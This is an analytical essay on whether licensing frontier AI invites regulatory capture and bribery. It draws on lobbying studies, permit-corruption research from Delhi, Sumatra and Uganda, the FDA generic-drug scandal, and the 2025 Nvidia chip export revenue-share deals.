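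Companies also need allies, because few politicians will vote openly for higher profits. The American economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how companies find them. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies this theory to Sam Altman's 2023 call for an agency to license AI. Altman's warnings about extinction supplied the moral case, while OpenAI stood to gain from helping to set standards for everyone else. Microsoft soon backed licensing too, and its president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence.

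Yandle admits that he cannot know whether Altman's motives were altruistic, but his theory applies either way. The bootleggers and Baptists never have to meet, and a company can be both at once. The theory explains why a rule with both kinds of supporter lasts, but not whether the Baptists are right about the danger.

The R Street Institute relies too heavily on the theory. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but argues that AI safety laws create opportunities for capture however large the risks are. That is true, but whether a law is worth having still depends on the size of the risk. If a test substantially lowers the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, it may be worth requiring even if the companies that can afford it make some extra profit.

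### A $10 million rule, with and without an exemption

Suppose a licence costs each developer $10 million a year in tests, audits and staff, whatever its size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million, which may have no profit to pay it from. The smaller company would avoid this cost if the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the AI revenue figure in Anthropic's proposal.

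| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption removes the burden from small companies, where it was heaviest, and gives them a slight cost advantage over large ones. But a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue now has to pay $10 million for $2 million of extra sales. If its profit margin before this cost is 20%, it needs about $550 million in revenue to earn as much as it did just below the threshold. A company that expects its revenue to fall between the threshold and $550 million would do better to stop growing, or to delay some sales until the next year.

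This matters less in AI than in a slower-growing industry. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks. The jump could still encourage a successful start-up to sell itself to a large competitor that already has a compliance department, which would leave the market more concentrated.

For a company training frontier models, even the full $10 million is small. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) quotes an economist who said in early 2024 that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The licence in the example would add 1% to the cost of such a run. This is a good response to complaints about fees, but a weaker one to complaints about delay. If approval takes three months, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer with only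 one model has no sales but still has to pay its staff.

Anthropic's proposal sets a threshold for research spending as well as revenue, so a well-funded newcomer could need approval before it had earned anything. That is reasonable for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. But companies will also lobby over where to set these thresholds, and an established company benefits most from one just low enough to cover its closest rival.

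A limit on the number of licences would protect established companies far more than any of these costs. A newcomer as safe as the existing firms could still have to stay out or buy an existing licence. The current American proposals set standards instead of quotas, but an agency that takes years to process new applications could have much the same effect.

### Open-weight developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. These developers may earn little directly from their models, so a revenue exemption could cover a developer whose model is as capable as a large competitor's. The exemption would help least for a big company that gives its models away and makes its money elsewhere, because its research spending alone could bring it under the rules.

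For developers covered by the rules, the cost of complying may be a smaller problem than conditions they can't meet. A licence might require the developer to watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users and withdraw the model if a serious fault appears. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this for perhaps $10 million a year. But the same conditions would in effect ban open release, because a company can't do these things once it has published the model's parameters.

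*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI research group fast.ai, warns that proposals to regulate frontier models would leave a few companies in control of the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) similarly warns of a "digital feudalism" in which the best models stay behind paywalls. Its own example shows that this can happen without licensing. OpenAI approved the release of its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than the closed frontier models, which included OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later.

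Some open-weight developers, however, are technology giants. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that these companies can use openness to entrench their power. For example, a company that gives away a model can still control the computing power people need to run it, and the free model makes it harder for a start-up to charge for a competing one. An exemption for all open models could therefore protect an established company too.

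The safety case for treating open models more strictly is strong where the danger is severe. Stricter rules would benefit closed developers whether or not they had asked for them. That benefit is a reason to check that the rules cover only models with dangerous abilities, but it does not show that safety is a pretext.

### Do the companies that ask for licences want a moat?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI licensing to nuclear non-proliferation in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Its subtitle is "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents".

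Their two main complaints are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce will not keep many competitors out. Both could still be right if law-abiding companies gave up while reckless ones carried on, which would be the worst outcome for both competition and safety.

The R Street Institute thinks competition may make AI companies want the state to slow their rivals down. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in January 2025 that newcomers could catch up. In the institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, Adam Thierer observes that established AI companies often write regulation themselves. Lawmakers lack expertise, so they turn to the firms they want to regulate. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in September 2026 and outlined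 legislation in a second part in November. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

But falling prices give companies just as good a reason to avoid expensive rules, so we cannot tell what they want from competition alone. Their proposals are better evidence. Anthropic suggests exempting start-ups, which a company that wanted to keep them out would not normally do. Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, but under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint the government could test models and not block them. If OpenAI originally planned to use licences to keep competitors out, it seems to have dropped that plan.

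Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This weakens the moat theory, since a company that wanted a barrier to competitors would lobby for it in private too. These companies may instead support regulation publicly to improve their reputation, while expecting the strict version to fail.

Even if small firms are exempt, a large company might want licensing rules to burden other large companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this argument about Amodei's September essay. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Suppose Anthropic spends $100 million a year on such tests and a competitor spends $20 million. If the law requires each company to spend $100 million, Anthropic's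 costs stay the same and its competitor's rise by $80 million.

But a good safety law would do that too. If the tests work, the competitor has been saving $80 million by exposing the public to a risk, and the law stops this. If the tests achieve little, the law is mostly a burden on the competitor. Amodei's state of mind is the same in both cases, so it is a poor basis for judging the proposal. It would be more useful to find out whether the tests catch dangerous models, and whether cheaper tests would catch as many.

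Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, points out that some challengers were also asking the government to intervene. A company's motives still affect what it leaves out of its proposal. A developer that writes the first draft will tend to require what it finds easy, so lawmakers should look hardest for missing duties that would burden that developer.

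### Capture that makes rules weaker

Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry influence that makes regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. Suppose a law says that every frontier model must pass a test for biological weapons risk. Without changing the law, a company can persuade the agency to shorten the test, accept the company's own results, or pass a model that fails if the company promises to fix it later. The licence still exists, and customers may trust the model more than if nobody had tested it.

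Developers can agree on weak rules more easily than on barriers to entry. A barrier divides the industry because it hurts the companies it keeps out, while a weaker test saves money for every company that has to take it. An American congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. These figures include lobbyists for companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and they do not show what the lobbyists asked for.

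The AI industry does not appear to be united behind licensing. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) links the firm, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Calls to the White House also delayed President Trump's AI order in May 2026.

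Newcomers lobby for weak rules too. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in Mistral, a French start-up known for open models. He lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The exemption might have helped competition, but it would have done so by reducing oversight of a developer trying to compete with the leaders.

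The same rule can be too weak for large companies and too burdensome for small ones. One European expert worried that developers of general-purpose models would get their duties shifted to the companies that deploy the models. Suppose 5,000 small businesses have built products on a model that gives dangerous medical advice. The developer could fix the problem once. If the law instead requires each business to spend $20,000 testing for it, the total is $100 million, and many of the businesses cannot change the model.

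A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require its existing practices, because it then avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up. Karpf worries about the same conduct, but the harm to the public here is different. The standard may stay at the level the company had already reached, even if new models need a higher one.

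Officials can also weaken a law by not enforcing it. One interviewee recalled that Facebook had allowed advertisers to target housing adverts by race, and said that technology companies had broken some old rules for up to ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. An AI agency could have this problem from the start, since developers know far more about their models than it would. A stricter law would not help much if the agency could not detect violations.

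Critics of the labs in September 2026 worried more about this kind of capture than about regulation itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf objected to relying on outside monitors invited by the companies. He pointed out that banks put up with resident supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than Anthropic's June framework, which would let the government block unsafe models.

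People who fear capture also disagree about when to legislate. Dickinson thinks new laws for AI would entrench companies such as Google and Facebook, and would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, injury and contracts. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicts that lobbying by big technology companies will grow, and gives capture as one reason to consider regulating in advance. Waiting lets lawmakers learn more about the technology, but gives the leading companies time to become richer and harder to control. Dickinson's approach is attractive for harms that courts can put right afterwards, but offers much less protection against an engineered epidemic.

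### What studies of AI industry influence have found

Capture is hard to prove. Carpenter's test requires a researcher to say what the public interest called for, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the change. A company may get a rule it likes because it lobbied, or because the rule was a good idea. No study of AI regulation has yet met all three requirements, partly because there has been little regulation to study.

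Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They asked what the industry wanted from AI policy and how it tried to get it. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. An example is the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in ten.

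Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said developers were not trying to build barriers against competitors because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since by September 2026, as Karpf notes, Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The experts might answer differently now.

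The interviews are good evidence about the channels companies use to lobby, because much lobbying leaves no public record. They are weaker evidence about motive, because the experts were describing other people's intentions and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The sample was also small and not random. The interviews cannot show that lobbying changed a policy, and most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured at the time.

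Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Both are arguments for less regulation, so the study supports worries about weak rules more than worries about rules that protect established companies.

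The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles were chosen and what counts as capture. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing the subject, and lobbying appeared in 40% of them. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around international AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and lobbying appeared in only 3%. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled on final labels after discussion.

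The list also includes breaking existing privacy or copyright law, which is serious but need not involve influencing regulators. The study is useful as a catalogue of methods and the arguments that go with them. It cannot show how common capture is, and it contains no claim that these methods changed any rule.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, is a philosophical and political argument and reports no data. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, it warns that powerful companies could turn safety rules to their own advantage and critiques the remedies others have proposed. Such an argument can show how a rule might go wrong even when the public supports regulation, but not how often this happens or what a particular company intends.

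The most recent evidence concerns what companies tell regulators openly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, which researchers call information capture. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. It used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

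Companies' comments contained fewer citations than those of most other organisations. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave the legal work to the associations that represent them. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and only ten of the 38 were companies.

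Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right, but a company can have an information advantage without citing sources. It can describe a test that only its own engineers have run, or explain in a private meeting why a proposed standard would be unworkable. The study measures what companies put on the public record and provides little evidence about their motives or their influence elsewhere.

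It does not measure outcomes either, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Research on other American rules gives mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments from well-resourced groups to make a rule easier to defend in court, and then reject what those groups asked for.

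## What do permits outside AI show about bribery, delay and safety?

Economists have studied bribery closely in ordinary permits, such as driving licences in Delhi and truck checkpoints in Sumatra. These studies are good evidence of how officials set bribe prices and what happens to a safety test when officials sell passes. Drug approval is more like AI licensing, but the evidence there comes mostly from individual cases and is harder to generalise from.

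### Do more permits go with more corruption?

In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues counted the steps required to open a business legally in 85 countries in 1999. They worked from official documents, checked them with local law firms, and assumed the same kind of small company in every country. Canada required two steps and two days, while Mozambique required 19 steps and at least 149 business days. The average was about ten steps, 47 business days and fees equal to 47% of annual income per person. Real waits were probably longer, because these figures assume that no official delays anyone or asks for a bribe.

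Countries with more steps had more corruption. For 78 of the countries, the researchers used a corruption index that runs from 1 (most corrupt) to 10 (least corrupt). If two countries had the same income per person but one had twice as many steps, that country would score about 1.3 points lower on average.

The extra steps did not appear to keep out bad companies. Countries with more steps had fewer companies with international quality certificates, no less water pollution and no fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. Djankov and colleagues conclude that the steps mainly benefit politicians and officials, who use them to collect payments from companies.

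This is weaker evidence against safety rules than it seems. Of the ten or so steps in an average country, only about half a step concerned health, safety or the environment, and the standard company was exempt from any rules specific to its industry. Most of the rest was paperwork, such as notarising deeds and, in some countries, proving one's marital status. There is little reason to expect such paperwork to prevent poisonings, so its failure to do so is little evidence of how well a test designed to find a particular danger would work.

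The cause of the link between permit steps and corruption is also unclear. More steps may give officials more chances to take bribes, or corrupt officials may invent more steps. Weak courts could also cause both corruption and extra steps, since a well-meaning government that can't rely on its courts may screen companies in advance instead. Djankov and colleagues try to rule out innocent explanations. They find that the link is stronger in the richer half of the sample, whereas it should be stronger in poor countries if those countries had simply copied rules they could not enforce. Less democratic governments also tend to require more steps, even at the same level of income. These checks make the tollbooth explanation more likely, but a comparison of countries at one point in time can't prove it.

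The result may also depend on how researchers measure corruption. *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson 2005) found that countries where it takes longer to open a business look more corrupt on three indices based on ratings. The link disappeared when Svensson instead used the share of households reporting that officials had asked for or expected a bribe. That test covered only 35 countries and asked households rather than companies, so it doesn't refute the original finding. But some raters may assume that slow bureaucracies are corrupt.

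### What happens to a test when officials sell passes?

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) avoids much of this uncertainty because it reports an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 822 applicants for driving licences in Delhi to three groups. They offered one group a bonus for getting a licence quickly, gave another free driving lessons, and left the third alone for comparison. After the participants got their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise driving test.

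Both the bonus group and the lesson group were more likely to get licences than the comparison group, but the bonus group was also more likely to pay bribes and to get licences without knowing how to drive. According to the 2007 published version of *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, all the illegal payments went through private go-betweens called agents.

Officials failed many applicants whether or not they could drive. Applicants could avoid the test by paying an agent, who bribed the official. The researchers also found that agents' prices did not depend on the customer's driving skill.

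For example, suppose 50 of 100 applicants can drive, and the examiner fails 30 of those 50 and 30 of the others. Half of the 40 who pass can drive, the same share as among all applicants, so a licence is no evidence that its holder can drive. If the 60 who failed then buy a pass, everyone has a licence, and the examiner has been paid by 30 good drivers who should have passed anyway and 30 bad drivers who should have failed. In the theory of bribery, extortion from qualified applicants and the sale of false passes are separate problems, but in Delhi the same officials and agents did both.

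The test still measured driving skill to some extent, since free lessons helped people get licences. The experiment was limited to one city, and its bonus put some applicants in an unusual hurry. The researchers measured how well people drove, not how many accidents they later had. Still, the study is strong evidence that bribery can defeat the purpose of a safety licence, because the bonus group differed from the comparison group only by chance and by the offer of money.

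A more objective test would not necessarily have helped. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied truck routes in Sumatra, Indonesia, where officials at weigh stations only had to read a scale. Of the trucks in the study, 84% were more than 5% over the legal weight limit, and 42% were more than 50% over. Officials ticketed only 3% of the overweight trucks, and the other drivers paid bribes instead. Two thirds of the drivers whose trucks were not overweight also paid.

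The bribes did little to discourage the most harmful loads. By the standard engineering estimate, road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so a truck 50% over the limit does about five times as much damage as one at the limit. But on average the bribe rose by only 36 cents for each extra ton. At one weigh station, drivers could buy a coupon from a criminal organisation before setting out and then pay a flat fee whatever the truck's weight. Like the agents in Delhi, the coupon sellers charged the same price for a slight breach of the rules as for a serious one.

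### Checkpoints on the same road

In theory, officials who each set their own bribe will together charge too much, because each ignores the business the others lose when he raises his price. Olken and Barron tested this using the checkpoints on these routes. Between September 2005 and January 2006, after a peace agreement with separatist rebels, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh province. Many of them had been running checkpoints. The trucks also passed through neighbouring North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody. If officers there raised their prices, the most likely reason was that drivers now had fewer other officers to pay.

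From November 2005 to July 2006, surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. They blended in because drivers usually travelled with an assistant. Drivers paid about $40 a trip in bribes, or 13% of the trip's cost, which was more than the combined wages of the driver and assistant. Officers at a checkpoint typically took between 55 cents and $1.10, sometimes in cigarettes, and almost never named an offence.

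On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 per trip to fewer than three. In response, officers at the North Sumatra checkpoints raised their average bribe by roughly 5% to 8% for each 10% fall in the number of checkpoints on the route. Across the two roads in the study, the average number of checkpoints had fallen by 80% since early 2005. Olken and Barron estimate that this cut checkpoint payments by only 51%, because the remaining officers charged more.

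This shows that officers took account of what drivers had to pay elsewhere, but it doesn't clearly show that they overcharged. If a single boss had set every price, the remaining officers would have raised theirs just enough to collect the same total as before, whereas independent officers would have raised theirs by less. Most of the estimates cannot rule out a single boss, though a comparison between districts within Aceh suggests that officers set their own prices.

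In the simple model, independent officials are hard to tell apart from officials who answer to a single boss. Each of n independent officials charges 1/(n + 1) of the most that any applicant would pay. With 20 checkpoints, a small cut in their number would therefore cause a percentage rise in the price at the others about 95% as large as under a single boss.

That model also greatly exaggerates the damage. It predicts that 20 independent officers would together charge 20/21 of the most any driver would pay, and that only one trip in 21 would go ahead. Drivers actually paid 13% of their costs in bribes and kept driving. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have held back to avoid a political backlash that would close the checkpoints. The surveyors rode only on trips that took place, so they could not count the trips that bribes had prevented. They also travelled with companies that agreed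 to cooperate, which may not have been typical.

The study gives only modest support to the theory of holdup, which predicts higher bribes near the end of a trip. On the Meulaboh road, bribes rose by about 16% from the first checkpoint to the last. Bribes showed no clear rise on the road from Banda Aceh, perhaps because some trucks stopped at cities along the way and officers could not tell how far each one was going.

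Even on the Meulaboh road, the increase implies that each officer could take only about 0.5% of what the driver still stood to gain. The official in the earlier example of a $2 billion training run took half. Olken and Barron call the officers' weak bargaining position a puzzle. If AI officials were as weak, holdup would stop few models. But an official who alone decides whether a model can go on sale is probably in a stronger position than one of dozens of roadside officers.

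### Who pays the most?

In a survey of Ugandan companies, more than 80% said they needed to pay bribes, and those that paid spent about 8% of their total costs on them. Svensson (2002) used these data in *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* and found that whether a company had to pay depended mainly on its industry, because some industries need more from officials. Among those that paid, more profitable companies paid more, while companies with more "refusal power" (the ability to turn down a demand and do something else) paid less.

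A company whose equipment is easy to move or sell can more easily refuse to pay a bribe than one with an expensive plant that is useful only where it stands. These results fit the theory that officials target investments that owners cannot take elsewhere. But bribes may also raise profits, if officials do favours for the companies that pay them. A survey taken at one time can't fully separate these explanations.

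Svensson reports that the companies that paid no bribes had chosen to keep their contact with the government to a minimum. As a result, some may have gone without permits or public services that would have helped them grow, and a survey of bribes does not count that loss.

Evidence also suggests that officials adjust the bribes they demand to the person paying. On the roads to and from Aceh, trucks with more valuable cargo paid more. An officer with a visible gun collected about 17% more than one without, and each extra officer at a checkpoint added about 5%. *Is Bribery Really Regressive?*, a study of households in Peru and Uganda, found that richer people were more likely to bribe officials and paid larger bribes, though these took a smaller share of their income.

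The exact amounts in such surveys are less reliable. When Olken and Barron interviewed drivers who had just finished a trip, the drivers reported more than twice the bribes that surveyors had seen on trips around the same time. Drivers could keep whatever they did not spend on the road, so they had a reason to exaggerate to their employers. Clarke (2024) notes that managers who report bribes in local currency also give lower figures than managers who report them as a percentage. The same gap appears in answers about power cuts, so embarrassment about bribery does not explain it. Svensson's finding about which companies pay more is therefore probably more trustworthy than the 8% average.

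### Does a bribe save time?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1968 that, for economic growth, a rigid and honest bureaucracy could be even worse than a rigid and dishonest one. Daniel Kaufmann and Shang-Jin Wei tested whether bribes speed things up. According to NBER's *Bribery Does Not Reduce Bureaucracy*, they used international surveys that asked managers about corruption and time spent with officials, and found that companies that paid bribes tended to spend more time with officials.

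Kaufmann and Wei explain this with a model in which an official first obstructs companies, choosing to obstruct those that can pay more more heavily. Each company then pays to remove some of the obstruction. The bribe saves time once the official has created the delay, but the official would have created less delay if the company had been unable to pay.

*Deals and Delays*, by Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, uses World Bank surveys of companies to measure time spent waiting for a permit, rather than time spent with officials. Companies that reported being asked for a bribe, or expected to pay one, waited about 1.5 times as long as other companies for a construction permit, an operating licence or an electrical connection. They also took about 1.2 times as long to clear customs for exports and 1.4 times as long for imports.

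The pattern held when Freund and colleagues compared different applications by the same company, so it does not simply reflect badly run companies that both wait longer and attract more demands. They did not find that bribes helped most where the official rules were slowest, or that companies that paid more waited less, as would be expected if bribes sped up permits.

The study could not show that demands for bribes caused the delays. Officials have had more opportunities to ask for money from a company that has already waited three months, and some of the companies they asked may have refused to pay. The study also compared companies within corrupt systems, so it does not show how quickly an honest office would have worked.

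One company may still gain by paying to get round a slow system. In Georgia in 1999, an entrepreneur opening a company through the official route needed 69 business days and $375 in fees. According to Djankov and colleagues, a legal adviser would do it in three business days for $610. Most entrepreneurs would pay the extra $235. But if officials share in such fees, they have a reason to keep the official route slow, and everyone who can't afford the adviser has to wait.

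### When the official is a scientist

Drug approval resembles AI licensing more closely than any of these permits do, because reviewers judge technical evidence that outsiders cannot easily check and each approval can be worth millions of dollars. In the late 1980s, Mylan Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, suspected that reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were favouring its competitors. It hired private investigators, who searched a reviewer's household rubbish, and took their evidence to Congress. Several reviewers later pleaded guilty to accepting illegal payments or gifts from drug companies.

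The first generic version of a drug to reach the market can earn much more than later ones. A reviewer could therefore do a company a valuable favour by moving its application forward or delaying a competitor's, even without approving a bad drug. Such favours harmed honest companies and delayed competition, but patients taking the approved drug might have noticed nothing wrong.

Investigators also found that some companies had cheated on the tests. A generic drug maker has to show that its copy acts in the body like the brand-name drug. One manufacturer, Vitarine, had the brand-name drug tested in place of its own copy. Even an honest reviewer could have approved the copy on that evidence. An AI developer could similarly send evaluators a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

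Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. It lets the FDA temporarily bar offending companies from seeking new generic approvals, bar convicted individuals from working for drug companies, impose fines, and withdraw approvals that a company obtained through bribery or fraud. For a company that depends on new approvals, a ban is a much greater threat than a fine. But the law applied to the whole American industry at once, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much corruption it prevented.

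Congress kept the approval requirement, and the best-known argument for it is thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear the drug for sale, despite pressure from the company. Doctors in other countries prescribed it to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. The United States had only a few cases.

At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey had to keep objecting, so she repeatedly asked for better evidence that the drug was safe. A corrupt reviewer seeking a bribe could have sent the company the same requests. A rule against asking for more evidence would have prevented extortion, but it would also have let thalidomide through.

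Statistical evidence about the benefits of drug approval is more mixed. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that this change had greatly reduced the number of new drugs, with little sign that fewer ineffective ones were reaching patients. Critics replied that drug discovery was slowing down for other reasons too. Averages like these are also a poor measure of protection against rare disasters, which is the main reason to license frontier models.

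### Would AI licensing work the same way?

The studies of Delhi, Uganda and Sumatra are relevant beyond poor countries with weak institutions. The generic drug scandal took place at a respected American agency, and Djankov and colleagues found that the link between entry rules and corruption was stronger in richer countries. An AI agency would have much in common with the offices in these studies, because its decisions would be valuable and outsiders would struggle to tell a deserved refusal from a dishonest one.

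False passes could be even harder to detect among AI models than among Delhi drivers. The Delhi researchers could identify unqualified drivers by testing them in a car, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might escape human control. Repeating a test for biological weapons risk would be more practical, but it would require experts and access to the model without its usual safeguards. Independent researchers would probably discover some false passes after release by finding ways to misuse the model. By then it might be too late to prevent harm, especially if the developer had published the weights.

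The Ugandan results suggest that officials would demand the most from developers with the most to lose. A frontier developer's revenue and training costs are often public, so an official could estimate how much it can pay.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than driving licence applicants, so an official could negotiate with each one separately and would not need agents or a standard price. Abuse would be harder to prove with so few cases. With 822 applicants, researchers can see that officials fail good drivers as well as bad ones. If an agency reviews ten models a year and delays two whose developers have criticised the government, that could easily be a coincidence.

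Publicity would offer some protection. Olken and Barron presented their early results at a press conference in April 2006, and Aceh's provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in the province fell by more than a quarter, though the estimated effect depends on the method used. Journalists would cover the refusal of a major AI model far more closely than a truck driver's bribe of a packet of cigarettes. But publicity works best against payments that officials have to hide, and a minister who obtains a new data centre in return for a permit may announce it publicly.

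AI companies are also much better able to resist than truck drivers, who told the researchers that officers had beaten some of them for paying too little. A developer can sue, lobby or complain to the press, and it can investigate officials as Mylan did. Mylan had a strong reason to investigate because it thought its competitors were getting better treatment. But if an AI agency made similar demands of every developer, each might rather pay than quarrel with its regulator.

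## What happened when export licences for AI chips became negotiable?

In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for licences to export them. These licences are compute permits, and this is the best documented case of a government charging for one. Congress has since published the licence records and questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Timothy Teter, under oath.

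### From a ban to a 25% share

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration barred it from China anyway in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The ban put Nvidia in a weak bargaining position and exposed it to holdup, because it had already spent money on a chip that few customers elsewhere would want when they could buy better ones.

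Trump described the bargaining to reporters that August. Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). Capital Brief quotes Trump's reply: "I want 20% if I'm going to approve this for you". Huang countered with 15%, and Trump agreed. AMD accepted the same rate for its MI308 chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to "approved customers" in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The government now wanted 25% of the sales. Huang explained the origin of that figure on 1 December 2026 in an interview with members of two House committees, which released the transcript three days later. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he said (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip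 sales, CEO says*). Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, but accepted 25% when Trump decided on it.

Trump's opening demand rose from 20% to 50% between the two deals, and the agreed share rose from 15% to 25%. He may have learned from the first deal that Nvidia would agree to a charge. Permission to sell the H200 was also worth more. Holdup is a poor explanation for the increase, because Nvidia can sell the H200 in other countries, so it could more easily have walked away from the second deal.

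Huang is an imperfect witness. By the committee chairmen's count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times (Bower, 2026, *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors*). White House lawyers had urged his team to think carefully about what he disclosed. But Nvidia still needs licences from the Trump administration, so he had little reason to invent a demand that would embarrass it.

Teter's account sounds less like haggling. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* quotes Teter as saying that the president was "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. In this version, Huang explained the effect on Nvidia's business. Either way, the president was discussing the price of a permit with the company that wanted it.

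### Was the charge legal, and did Nvidia pay it?

The US Constitution bans taxes on exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the chip licences, also bars the government from charging a fee for considering an application. On the day Trump confirmed the 15% deal, Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called it potentially unconstitutional.

The government can charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which did not reliably reflect how much an exporter used the harbour. A share of revenue is also a poor measure of the service provided. If testing a shipment costs $100,000, a 15% charge would take $1.5 million from a $10 million order and $150 million from a $1 billion order.

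Teter told the committees that Nvidia had refused to pay the 15%, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". The company shipped few H20s under the deal and paid nothing on them. The deal thus seems to have raised no money from Nvidia, though Teter's evidence does not cover AMD.

Nvidia is a good example of a firm that could "just say no", as Sidak put it. But it did not have to fight, because the government had no lawful way to collect the money and never created one for the H20. Refusing to pay also did not stop Nvidia from getting permission to sell a better chip a few months later.

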